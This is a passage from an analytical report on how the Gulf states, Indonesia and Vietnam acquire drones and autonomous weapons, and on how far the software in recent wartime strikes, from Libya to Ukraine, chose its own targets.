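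Ukraine offers a similar network built around experienced crews. According to Vakulina (2026), President Zelensky said Ukraine would provide its complete air defence system, including maritime drones and electronic warfare. *Zelensky visits the Middle East* (Sienicki, 2026) reports that Ukrainian instructors had by then spent three weeks helping forces in the region. Ukraine then signed ten-year agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) describes a programme with at least ten kinds of export contract, joint production lines and fixed annual funding. In return, Ukraine wants Patriot missiles and help with energy.

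Deliveries of Ukrainian interceptors to the Gulf have lagged behind diplomacy. In March, Gulf governments were already asking for interceptors, but Ukraine still had a wartime freeze on arms exports, according to Fortune (2026). Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported in April that the UAE had secured exclusive Gulf rights to interceptors from the Ukrainian firm Skyfall, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but that a severe shortage of operators and incomplete integration were delaying the first deliveries. In September, Bloomberg found that no Ukrainian company had publicly announced a commercial sale in the Gulf, although some said they could make more interceptors than their own ministry ordered. The April and September reports are compatible if the first interceptors came under an agreement between governments, or if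 the companies kept their contracts quiet.

The war also changed production at EDGE's main site outside Abu Dhabi, where staff who usually make parts for the oil and aerospace industries moved to weapons work and teams began working three shifts a day. The group told Shephard that the attacks had "accelerated" its plans. The war is therefore likely to increase local production as well as imports, though the extra shifts are not evidence that the weapons are becoming more advanced.

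### Defending against many attackers at once

Air defence is the strongest case for letting software decide on each shot, because missiles leave little time to react and drones can arrive in large numbers. A ballistic missile falling at two kilometres a second covers its last 40 kilometres in 20 seconds, which leaves a person time to do little more than agree with the computer. A Shahed drone flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so if a radar detects it 20 kilometres away, the defenders have nearly seven minutes. An operator who needs 20 seconds to check each target could approve about 20 shots in that time. If 100 drones arrive together, the defenders need five such operators, none of whom can hesitate or make a mistake. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the pressure to automate against drones comes more from their numbers than their speed.

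Gulf states are also short of operators. They can buy interceptors much faster than they can train people to fly them, so they have good reason to prefer a system that lets one person supervise dozens.

The moral case for autonomous interception is also stronger than for an autonomous attack on a ground vehicle, because the target has nobody on board, is already flying towards people, and may kill them if the defender doesn't fire. The US directive's exemption for supervised base and ship defences fits this reasoning. Because the Geneva definition refers to loss of life, it may not cover an interceptor that can only hit drones, but one that could also bring down a helicopter would be harder to exclude.

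The main danger is that the software mistakes something else for an attacker. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. People have made the same kind of mistake under the same pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Requiring a person to approve each shot is therefore a weak safeguard, as Bode's account of air defence operators also suggests.

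People can exercise more control before an attack by setting the conditions under which the system may fire. The ICRC recommends that states limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the area, duration and scale of its use, and that people remain able to intervene and switch it off. The general laws of war still apply.

In the Gulf, limiting automatic fire by area or by time involves a difficult choice. An area limit could allow automatic fire over the sea or desert but require a person's approval over a city, where wreckage from a downed drone can kill people. But cities and refineries most need defending, and a person there would have the least time to approve fire against drones that got past the outer zone. A time limit could restrict automatic fire to alerts during which civil aircraft stay away. Closing the airspace would be costly for states whose economies depend on their airports,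 and an enemy could force repeated closures by sending a few cheap drones.

Target type is the most useful limit on automatic fire and the hardest to get right. A ballistic missile is hard to mistake for anything else. A Shahed drone flies low, at about the speed of a helicopter or light aircraft, so the software must also check size, shape, course and the absence of an identification signal. A medical helicopter with a broken transponder might match a drone on several of these features. Commanders could therefore reasonably allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles over a wide area and at drones only in a narrow one.

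These arguments do not apply to a loitering munition that searches for vehicles, even if it comes from the same company and uses similar guidance software. The vehicles may have people inside and may not be attacking anyone, and the crew can usually wait for a person to look at the target.

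## How do Vietnam and Indonesia acquire autonomous systems?

The Gulf monarchies can afford almost any drone on the market, but the war with Iran left them short of people to operate the ones they wanted. Indonesia and Vietnam have smaller budgets and larger armed forces, so they are short of both money and skills. Indonesia has mostly tried to buy foreign designs along with the right to build them at home, while Vietnam has relied more on a state company to develop its own.

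### What a state needs in order to adopt a new weapon

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), arguing that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much a force must reorganise to use it. The cost is lower when civilian industry already makes most of the parts. Horowitz judged a force's ability to reorganise by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, since older organisations have more people with a stake in existing methods.

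Few navies have mastered aircraft carriers, because carriers are expensive and require a navy to rebuild itself around them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but established militant groups adopted it more slowly than new ones because it did not fit their organisation. A state that cannot adopt an innovation can ally with one that has, look for a cheaper counter, or stay neutral.

Austin Wyatt's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion*, applies the theory to autonomous weapons in Southeast Asia, with Indonesia and Singapore as its cases. Wyatt assesses each state's threats, resources, organisational capital and public receptiveness, and whether its forces can develop or copy the specialised way of fighting that the weapons require. Wyatt then weighs five possible Indonesian responses to a future "demonstration point", when autonomous weapons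 first prove their worth in war. Indonesia could adopt them to a limited extent, develop a counter, balance against the states that have them, side with one of those states, or reassert its neutrality.

Indonesia's record since 2020 looks most like limited adoption. It has bought or sought armed drones from several countries without committing itself to any one supplier, and human operators choose the targets for most of these models. Money explains the delays better than reorganisation does, though this may partly reflect the evidence, because contracts are better documented publicly than changes in training.

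Autonomy could make reorganisation easier or harder. A force needs fewer trained pilots when software flies the aircraft and finds vehicles, so an army that changes slowly might adopt such software faster than it adopted ordinary armed drones. But checking the software takes test ranges, and engineers and lawyers who understand it, and a force that lacks pilots probably lacks those too. A ministry could therefore buy an autonomous weapon easily but struggle to control it.

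### Indonesia's own drone and its first imports

Indonesia tried to build an armed drone. A group of state agencies and companies designed the Elang Hitam ("Black Eagle"), a medium-altitude aircraft meant to carry weapons, and showed a prototype in December 2019. The first flight, planned for 2020, was delayed. In 2022 the national research agency redirected the project to civilian use.

Indonesia acquired armed drones sooner by importing them. By the early 2020s its air force had Chinese CH-4 armed drones, which resemble the American Reaper. In 2023 the defence ministry ordered 12 Anka drones from Turkish Aerospace Industries, a contract press reports valued at $300 million. Indonesia was to assemble half of them. An operator chooses the targets for both types of drone.

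### What Indonesia has signed with Baykar

Baykar's larger plan dates from 12 February 2025, when President Erdoğan visited Indonesia. The Aviationist's *Baykar Signs Deal with Indonesia for TB3, Akinci Drones and Production Facility* (2025) reported that Indonesia would get 60 TB3s, nine Akincis and a drone factory. Baykar's partner was Republikorp, a private Indonesian defence holding company. Breaking Defense (2025) attributed the numbers to Republikorp and said the companies had not disclosed the deal's value. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported "up to" nine sets of Akincis.

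Indonesia and Türkiye signed a memorandum of understanding to produce the drones, according to Rahmat's Janes report, *Indonesia, Türkiye sign MOU to produce Bayraktar, Akinci UAVs*. The Indonesian president's office confirmed to Janes the next day that nobody had signed a contract for the drones at the event. Indonesia had been discussing Baykar's aircraft since at least 2022, so its interest was real, but the headlines wrongly reported a purchase.

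Under the agreement, Baykar contributes to manufacturing and provides technology transfer and training, while Republikorp handles regulation, infrastructure, the certification of local experts and the drones' integration into Indonesia's defence industry. Their joint venture is meant to manufacture, assemble and maintain the drones. That description could cover a plant that makes wings and electronics or one that only assembles kits from Turkey.

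In May 2026 the two companies signed an updated agreement at SAHA in Istanbul, this time for the jet-powered Kizilelma. Kadidal and Sharma (2026) report in Janes that Baykar promised 12 aircraft from 2028 and that the agreement allows for up to 48. The framework proposes maintenance and overhaul facilities in Indonesia. Servicing the aircraft would give Indonesian engineers useful work but teach them much less about its software than designing it would.

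It is also not settled who will buy the drones. Republikorp can form a joint venture, but it does not operate an air force, so the defence ministry would have to pay for them. The ministry was directly involved in the larger deals of 2025. *Turkey, Indonesia sign multibillion-dollar warplane, frigate deals* (Yaylali, 2025) describes a July 2025 contract for 48 KAAN fighters, a crewed Turkish jet still in development. The Indonesian defence minister attended the signing, which followed a framework agreement between the two governments in June. Officials also finalised a deal for two Turkish frigates in July.

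The table separates what the parties have announced from what they have signed, financed and delivered.

| Item | Announced | Signed | Financed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 TB3s and nine Akincis, with a factory | February 2025 | Memorandum between companies; no purchase contract at the event | Unclear | None reported |
| 12 Kizilelmas, possibly rising to 48 | May 2026 | Agreement between companies | Unclear | Due from 2028 |
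| 12 Ankas | 2023 | Contract with the ministry | Unclear | None in the Turkish government's December 2026 summary |
| 48 KAAN fighters | June 2025 | Contract, July 2025 | Unclear | Due over ten years |
| Two Istif-class frigates | July 2025 | Contract, July 2025 | Unclear | None reported |
| Harimau tanks | 2010s | Production contract | At least partly | First batch |

Indonesian arms deals often stall over financing. A large foreign contract usually takes effect only after Indonesia makes an advance payment and its finance ministry arranges a loan. Indonesia signed for 42 French Rafale fighters in February 2022, but the contract came into force in three parts, the last in January 2024. Joint development has gone worse. Indonesia agreed to pay a fifth of the cost of developing South Korea's KF-21 fighter, fell years behind on its payments, and in 2025 settled on paying well under half the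 original sum in return for less technology. If the Baykar venture follows the same pattern, the know-how Indonesia receives will depend on how promptly it pays.

KAAN may be at a similar stage. Haberler's *Türkiye-Endonezya Savunma İşbirliği KAAN ile Zirveye Ulaşacak* (2026) reports that on 17 August 2026, more than a year after the contract, Turkey's procurement chief, Haluk Görgün, still spoke of Indonesia acquiring the jet "in the near future". He may have meant delivery, but the phrase is also consistent with a contract that had not yet taken effect.

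Görgün returned to Jakarta and met President Prabowo Subianto on 1 December 2026 to discuss joint production and technology sharing. Anka Haber's *Türk savunma sanayinden Güneydoğu Asya'da üç yeni ofis* (2026), which relays a statement from Görgün's agency, lists the existing Indonesian projects, including contracts for the KAAN and the frigates, a joint venture for the TB3 and Akinci, and a supply project for the Anka. The Kizilelma is not on the list. The only completed deliveries it reports are the first production batch of the Harimau tank, which the Turkish company FNSS makes with the Indonesian state company PT Pindad. During the same trip to Indonesia and Malaysia, the Turkish firms Havelsan and DESAN opened three offices.

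The tank is the best evidence that Turkey and Indonesia can jointly produce weapons in Indonesia, and it took about a decade from the start of development. A tank is also easier to produce than an autonomous system, since the Indonesian manufacturer Pindad already built armoured vehicles and the crew aims the gun.

Turkey has so far supplied Indonesia with fewer weapons than their announced deals suggest. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, SIPRI's annual summary (George, Djokic et al., 2026), ranks Indonesia as the eighteenth-largest importer of major arms in 2021–25. Italy supplied 40% of its imports, the United States 16% and France 14%, so Turkey's share was below 14%. If all the Turkish deals went ahead, Turkey could become one of Indonesia's main suppliers in the 2030s.

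### Vietnam after Russian arms

Vietnam started out far more dependent on a single supplier. Russia provided more than 80% of Vietnam's arms imports between 1995 and 2022, according to *Vietnam's parade sees a military eager to shed its Soviet roots* (2025), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, and deliveries have slowed sharply since the invasion of Ukraine. Switching suppliers is hard because Vietnam's forces use Russian specifications throughout. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg that Vietnam cannot simply connect Western equipment to Russian systems and has to build a separate military ecosystem.

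Small drones partly avoid the problem of making new weapons work with Vietnam's Russian equipment. A loitering munition with its own launcher and control tablet does not have to exchange data with a Russian radar, while a new fighter needs compatible missiles and radios and trained ground crews. Vietnam has considered buying American F-16s for years but has hesitated, partly because of how Beijing and Moscow might react.

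ISEAS (2024), a Singapore research institute, describes a Vietnamese strategy that includes retrofitting Soviet and Russian equipment and developing the country's own industry. Vietnam has also looked for more foreign suppliers. The United States ended its ban on lethal arms sales to Vietnam in 2016, and the two countries established a Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in 2023. *Charting the Course of Vietnam-U.S. Defence Cooperation (1995-2025)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes this process as cautious and deliberate.

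The partnerships have led to modest publicly known purchases. According to George and colleagues, Vietnam was not among the 40 largest arms importers in 2021–25, the smallest of which received 0.5% of the world total. It was the second-largest customer of Czechia, a small exporter. These figures may omit secret deals. The New York Times reported in 2023, citing a leaked Vietnamese government document, that Hanoi planned to pay for Russian weapons through a joint oil venture in Siberia. The decline in Russian deliveries is well documented, but it may be larger than Vietnam intended.

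More suppliers are due at the Hanoi fair in December 2026. Yên Chi (2026), in *Loạt vũ khí tối tân sắp hội tụ tại Hà Nội*, expected an American MQ-9 Reaper, a Japanese cardboard drone and Turkish interceptor drones. None of these is a purchase. The 2024 fair produced 16 contracts worth $286 million, while Vietnam's 2025 defence budget was about $11 billion.

### Viettel and the drones it has shown

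Vietnam's defence ministry controls both the armed forces and most of the industry that supplies them. *Enhancing Defence Industry and Technology Cooperation with Vietnam*, a study by India's National Maritime Foundation, explains that the ministry's General Department of Defence Industry directs development, manufacturing and procurement, and that a company under the ministry handles most imports and exports. Viettel, a military-owned company that began in telecommunications and runs a large mobile network, now makes radars, air defence missiles, howitzers and drones. Reforms that took effect in 2025 let private companies produce weapons for the first time, but Viettel remains the main maker of military drones.

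Vietnam's interest in armed drones predates the war in Ukraine. Oryx (2022), an open-source research site, describes a twin-boom aircraft at a military exhibition in September 2020 with two mock-up missiles under its wings. The site believed that Viettel had designed it. Since then, Viettel has shown a wider range of drones, and a state shipbuilding institute has tested an attack boat.

| System | Type | Role of the software, as described | Public evidence |
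|---|---|---|---|
| VU-R50 and VU-R70 | Reconnaissance drones | Recognises targets and sends data | Shown in 2024 |
| VU-MALE | Long-range drone that can carry weapons | No targeting role described | Shown by Viettel |
| VU-C2 | Loitering munition | Searches, detects and locks on | Shown in 2024 |
| VTUAV | Loitering munition | Acquires targets and locks on | Mock-up in Istanbul, May 2026 |
| Naval attack drone | Explosive boat | Machine vision | Test video on state television |

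VietNamNet reports that Viettel designed and made its drones entirely in Vietnam, though that probably does not extend to every chip and camera sensor. *Viet Nam boasts four distinctive advantages in global drone race* (2026), from the government news service VGP, reports that in March 2026 the science minister named software and integration with East Asia's electronics supply chain among the country's advantages. The claim of domestic design is therefore more plausible for the code and airframe than for the electronics.

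Viettel's VU-C2 drone comes closest to choosing its own target. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese UAV ingenuity lights up the skies* (2026) reports that it can detect a target and lock on autonomously, then attack at more than 130 kilometres an hour "under command authorization". GBP, a trade publisher, says it is for daytime use against infantry and light vehicles. "Under command authorization" could mean that a person authorises each attack, in which case the VU-C2 is not an autonomous weapon, or that a commander authorises the mission and the software then chooses and attacks the target.

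The description of the VTUAV is clearer about human control. Army Recognition's *Vietnam Unveils Viettel Recon Drones and Loitering Munitions for High-Intensity Warfare* (2026) lists AI target acquisition, lock-on and strike functions "with operator confirmation". The VTUAV weighs eight kilograms, flies for 40 minutes and attacks infantry and light vehicles. The VU-C2 has the same weight, electric motor and targets, so the VTUAV may be the same munition, or a closely related one, under an export name.

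Army Recognition also lists "fully autonomous pre-programmed missions" and an autonomous ability to strike "designated targets". A pre-programmed mission could mean flying to coordinates that a person entered or searching an area for anything that matches a profile. "Designated" suggests that a person has picked the target, but the term could also describe a weapon with a setting that skips confirmation. Viettel, which holds the code, could settle the question by publishing what the weapon does after launch if the operator never responds.

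The VTUAV-M, a reconnaissance drone shown alongside the munition, flies home when jamming cuts off its communications or satellite navigation. The munition has a self-termination mode, but the description doesn't specify what triggers it. Militarnyi's *Vietnam Develops Its Own Naval Drone*, a Ukrainian report based on the television video, infers that the boat's target acquisition system would instead keep guiding it if the signal failed. The boat would count as autonomous only if it could then search for a ship by itself.

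These descriptions come mostly from Viettel, state-controlled media and trade journalists at exhibitions. They are good evidence that Vietnamese engineers are building target recognition into weapons, but weak evidence about how well it works, because a mock-up cannot show whether the software can tell a soldier from a farmer. The descriptions also do not include purchase quantities or name the units that would use the munitions, so it is unclear whether Vietnam has adopted any of these weapons beyond trials.

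### What Vietnamese officers take from Ukraine

Vietnamese military writers have drawn separate lessons about attacking with drones and defending against them. Senior Colonel Dang Dong Tien of the army's General Department of Technology wrote about attack in *On the use of unmanned aerial vehicles in recent military conflicts* (2024), published in National Defence Journal, the defence ministry's theoretical journal. Tien identifies greater autonomy, swarms and the conversion of cheap commercial drones into weapons as the main trends from Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Because the sides may lose up to 10,000 drones a month, a drone's low cost matters more than its survival.

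Tien treats less human intervention as a gain in efficiency and does not discuss who should authorise a strike. He describes loitering munitions in general as working on a "fully autonomous principle", though most makers advertise theirs as needing an operator's approval. He also writes that the Russian Lancet navigates by AI or by preloaded coordinates, which involve very different levels of autonomy. One officer's article is not doctrine, but an army that believes its competitors already use fully autonomous weapons has a reason to want them.

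In *Use of the army air defence force for engaging drones* (National Defence Journal, 2024), Senior Colonel Nguyen Van Duc of Vietnam's Air Defence – Air Force Academy proposes observation posts down to district level, fixed and mobile units around important sites, and a reserve. Local forces and militia would make up the largest group, including squads that shoot at low-flying drones with infantry weapons. Although Duc's examples of enemy threats include independent and swarming drones, the defence he proposes relies mostly on people with guns, missiles and radios.

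Adoption-capacity theory helps explain the difference. Vietnam has long prepared for a "people's war", in which militia fight alongside the regular army, so adding drone watchers to the militia requires little reorganisation. An automated air defence network would require much more, because the army would have to connect Russian and domestic radars, train technicians and let officers far from the site control the firing.

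Vietnam's defence ministry now seems to want both traditional methods and new technology in its air defences. On 30 April 2026 the defence minister, General Phan Văn Giang, chaired a meeting on a "Sustainable Air Defence Dome", a plan for layered defences with early detection and rapid interception. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam advances 'air defence dome' strategy, UAV countermeasures* (2026) reports that the plan draws on traditional experience as well as new technology, and that a workshop the previous month discussed advanced radars and electronic warfare. The article does not specify which decisions the network would automate. If many drones arrived together, Vietnam would face the same pressure as the Gulf states, and its militia could shoot only at those flying low and close.

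### Who writes the software

If jamming prevented operators from approving attacks, a general might want the drones to keep attacking without approval. An Indonesian general could ask Baykar to change the software, but Baykar or the Turkish government could refuse. As in the Gulf, building the drones locally would not remove this obstacle without access to the code. A Vietnamese general would ask Viettel, which also answers to the defence ministry. The change could take less time, and outsiders would have no reliable way to learn of it.

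An update that Baykar first wrote for the Turkish army could give Indonesia automatic targeting that its own officers never specified. Indonesia's defence ministry can decline the update, but it may then have to go without better navigation or protection against jamming from the same package. Which settings the crew can access depends on how Baykar designed the control station.

Technology transfer could narrow the gap if the contract covers source code, the tools to test it and the data used to train the recognition software. An Indonesian team with all three could check how the system confuses vehicles or restrict it to ships, which would be impossible with only production drawings. The phrase "technology transfer" in the companies' public statements could mean either arrangement, and suppliers seldom give away software that customers would otherwise pay them to maintain.

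Indonesian commanders still decide when to use the drones and under what rules, and their operators decide whether to strike with the TB3 and Akinci. It is less certain that operators would make that decision with the Kizilelma, because the software Indonesia would receive in 2028 may differ from the current version.

Vietnam controls its own code, but this does not mean closer control over its weapons, because the same ministry writes the requirement, owns the developer, buys the product and would carry out the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires of Vietnam. If Viettel's software performs badly near civilians, the officials best placed to know would also be the ones who approved it. Indonesia has no such treaty duty, and its review would depend on data from Baykar, but its lawyers could at least question a seller outside the ministry. A possible agreement among Southeast Asian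 states could add an obligation for both countries.

The two routes may also converge. Vietnam displayed the VTUAV at SAHA to sell it, and a buyer of that munition would depend on Viettel as Indonesia depends on Baykar. Indonesia's earlier domestic project shows why it is harder for a buyer to become a developer. Factory workers can learn to build an aircraft within a few years, but writing and testing targeting software requires a team that the state keeps paying after the first prototype fails.

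## How much autonomy do these weapons use in war?

Only the crew knows which mode a drone was in when it struck, even though manufacturers such as Viettel and Baykar can read their own drones' code. Outsiders have to infer the mode from video, wreckage and official statements. Video of a drone diving on a truck looks the same whether a pilot steered it all the way, a pilot marked the truck and let the software finish the attack, or the software found the truck by itself. Wreckage usually identifies the model and sometimes the onboard computer, but a drone with an autonomous mode may have been flown manually.

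Statements by manufacturers and governments are also weak evidence of how much autonomy was used. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate autonomy, and governments accused of using it have legal and diplomatic reasons to deny it. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treats the two kinds of statement as about equally credible.

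Strikes can be sorted by who chose the target. In a remotely controlled strike, a person steers the weapon, or aims and releases it, while watching the target. In a strike with automatic final guidance, a person picks the target and software completes the attack. This category includes drones that fly to coordinates a person entered before launch. In a machine-chosen strike, software picks the target within limits that people set, such as an area or a class of vehicle. If the evidence fits more than one category, the strike is best classed as "unknown".

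### Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020 the Government of National Accord, the UN-recognised Libyan government in Tripoli, launched an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey armed the government side. A year later the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo, reported that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked Haftar's retreating troops and convoys. It wrote that the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Rešlová's teaching case on the ICRC's website, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the passage.

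According to a note from Utrecht University, these few lines are the only reference to the use of an autonomous weapon in the Panel's 548-page report. UNIDIR found little technical detail in the report. The Panel stated how the munitions worked without explaining how it knew.

Much of the dispute is over the Panel's wording. The Panel wrote "or", so a reader cannot tell whether an armed drone or a Kargu-2 made any particular attack. The phrase "without requiring" a data link describes what the munitions could do, but their crews may have kept the link open. The Panel also wrote that "these suffered significant casualties" directly after naming Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, so the phrase may refer to the systems and their crews. A 2021 article in The Verge, which Rešlová reprints, applied the phrase to Haftar's forces as a whole.

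Two analysts quoted in that article disagreed about what to infer. Zak Kallenborn, who was among the first to report on the passage, thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the munitions picked targets with machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that a crew could use the Kargu-2 autonomously but saw no proof that one had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is closer to the text, which supports a claim about the munition's capability. Kallenborn himself noted that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously.

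STM, which makes the Kargu-2, rejected the Panel's account, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The EurAsian Times quotes STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, as referring to "a manual operator pressing a button". These denials do not settle the matter either, because STM advertised the Kargu-2 at the time as having machine learning that could engage a vehicle or a person.

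İsmail Demir, who then headed Turkey's procurement agency, instead said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear mechanism for issuing the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. That may be true, but the Panel described an offensive by Libyan government forces, and Turkish procedures would not necessarily bind a Libyan crew. Turkey also had a reason unrelated to autonomy to play down the Kargu-2, since supplying it broke the arms embargo.

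UNIDIR guessed that the munitions could pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not set priorities or apply the law. It argued that if they only locked on to something and followed it, they resembled heat-seeking missiles. The definition agreed in Geneva in September 2026 makes part of this argument unnecessary, because it depends only on what a weapon can do. Someone investigating the deaths of Haftar's soldiers would still need to know what the munitions did on the day, and the grade for that is unknown.

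### Karabakh and the fighting between India and Pakistan

In its 44-day war with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, Azerbaijan flew Turkish TB2 drones, whose operators chose the targets, and Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop. The Harop is a larger descendant of the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that can wait over an area for up to nine hours. Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes the Harop, added a camera and a data link, and says an operator approves the attack and can call it off. According to some published descriptions, the Harop can also home in on radars by itself, as the Harpy does.

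Most public evidence from the war is film that Azerbaijan's defence ministry released, some of it from the cameras of munitions as they dived. Open-source researchers, including those at Oryx, used such images to count destroyed vehicles. The images are good evidence of losses, and they also show that a data link was working during the filmed strikes, so an operator could probably see the target and may well have chosen it. But a munition that homes in on a radar without a data link sends back no film. Published footage therefore over-represents attacks that involved people, and it cannot show how many Armenian radars, if any, Harops destroyed on their own.

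The Harop reappeared in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. On 8 May Pakistan's military announced that it had shot down 25 Harops and displayed wreckage. India's defence ministry said its forces had attacked air defence radars and other equipment at several places in Pakistan and had disabled an air defence system at Lahore. A Harop might attack a radar without an operator, so machine-chosen strikes are more likely in this conflict than in an attack on trucks. But neither government explained how individual munitions found their targets, and the wreckage could not show this.

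India in turn accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones to 36 places on the night of 8 May. Its first examination of the wreckage suggested that they were Songars, Turkish drones that carry a gun or small munitions, which an operator aims through a camera. India suggested that Pakistan was partly trying to probe its air defences, a task that needs no targeting software. Indian forces also displayed remains of the YIHA III, the Turkish-Pakistani attack drone that Janes links to Baykar's Sivrisinek. Published descriptions do not establish how the YIHA III finds its target, so identifying the model from wreckage does not show its grade of autonomy.

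Turkey's and Israel's roles in arming the two sides were politically awkward and drew most of the attention. Neither government had much to gain from discussing autonomy.

### Jamming and the last stage of an attack

The war in Ukraine offers better evidence, because specialists on both sides take apart large numbers of captured and crashed drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, states that until recently both sides used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack. The pilot of a small FPV drone finds a vehicle on the video feed and marks it. The software then follows that shape from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot loses the video.

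Armies want automatic guidance because the radio link tends to fail during the final approach, when the pilot needs it most. Jammers are usually on or near likely targets, so interference grows as the drone approaches, and hills, trees or buildings can block the signal as it dives. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Even if that is optimistic, an army that loses most of its drones to jamming has a strong reason to buy the software.

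A strike of this kind reduces human control a little, though it is not autonomous. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and if the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian steps into the road. If the marked vehicle passes behind a building, the software may lock on to a similar one on the other side and hit a vehicle the pilot did not choose.

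Longer-range jamming also encourages developers to write more capable software. If a jammer reaches 200 metres, the drone only needs to follow a large, clear shape for a few seconds. If it reaches three kilometres, the pilot has to hand over control when the vehicle is a few pixels wide or not yet in view. The software must then recognise a tank that no one has marked and, if there are several, choose one.

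Dependence on radio had already hurt Haftar's army in Libya, where, according to the UN Panel, the Turkish jamming system Koral neutralised its armed and reconnaissance drones. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

That outcome is not inevitable, because armies have other ways to counter jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable carries video and commands that radio jammers cannot block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. However, it is heavy, can snag, and limits the drone's range. A relay aircraft also helps, as in the November test in which a TB2 passed signals to two Skydagger drones. Cables suit short distances, and relays suit skies where a large drone can survive, so neither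 does much for a long-range attack drone such as Baykar's K2.

### Drones that apparently chose for themselves

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test in which software had apparently chosen its own targets. He told New Scientist that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters had flown to the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area for anything to attack. He was speaking at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and calls it a first "if confirmed".

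As far as the published accounts show, nobody watched the drones kill anyone. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a truck, and the company concluded that its machines had hit them. Artillery or a piloted drone could have done so, since this was an active front. The account also comes from a manufacturer and was given two years later. In its favour, Kokhanovskyy claimed only a single trial with a couple of dead, and the result could embarrass Ukraine. Шподарева also reports that a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions.

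The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contact with an operator on the roughly six drones in that group, and nobody detected radio signals from them. This alone proves little, because a drone flying to set coordinates needs no operator either. The drones also carried cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian computing module that costs a few hundred dollars. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the data on the module were not encrypted. Investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of object it should recognise and attack.

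That makes this one of the rare cases in which wreckage provides evidence about autonomy, but the evidence has limits. The investigators belong to one side of the war. New York Times reporters saw and photographed modules in two other drones, but the remains of the drone that killed the three people do not appear in their article. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system.

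"Fully autonomous" still overstates what happened. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators directed the drone to a particular petrol station and the software then looked for propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and missed them. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software selected only an aiming point; if the target was a tank, the software chose it. "Machine-chosen within set limits" is the better grade, because the drone would have attacked any matching object it recognised, but within narrow limits.

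Russia is a great power, and no equally well documented strike of 2026 seems to involve a weapon made or fired by Turkey, the Gulf states, Indonesia or Vietnam. Ukraine, which now offers drones to the Gulf, is testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths had been reported from those tests by late August.

The clearest demonstration outside the war took place in Sweden, which some scholars count as a middle power. In January 2026 a small BAE Systems drone running software from Scaleout found several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout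 and did not intervene. Шподарева points out that BAE's press release on the event did not mention the strike. The test shows that a small drone can do all this on a range without a pilot intervening, but not how often the software would choose badly in a town.

### Grading the cases

| Case | Grade | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB2 in Libya, Karabakh and Ukraine | Remotely controlled | Design of the drone; film from its camera | Armies release the clips they like |
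| Songar, India–Pakistan, 2025 | Probably remotely controlled | Design; wreckage India displayed | No account of individual attacks |
| FPV drones with lock-on, Ukraine | Human-chosen, automatic final guidance | Captured drones; users' accounts | Products differ and change quickly |
| Harop, Karabakh, 2020 | Probably human-chosen when filmed; otherwise unknown | Film from diving munitions | Attacks without a link leave no film |
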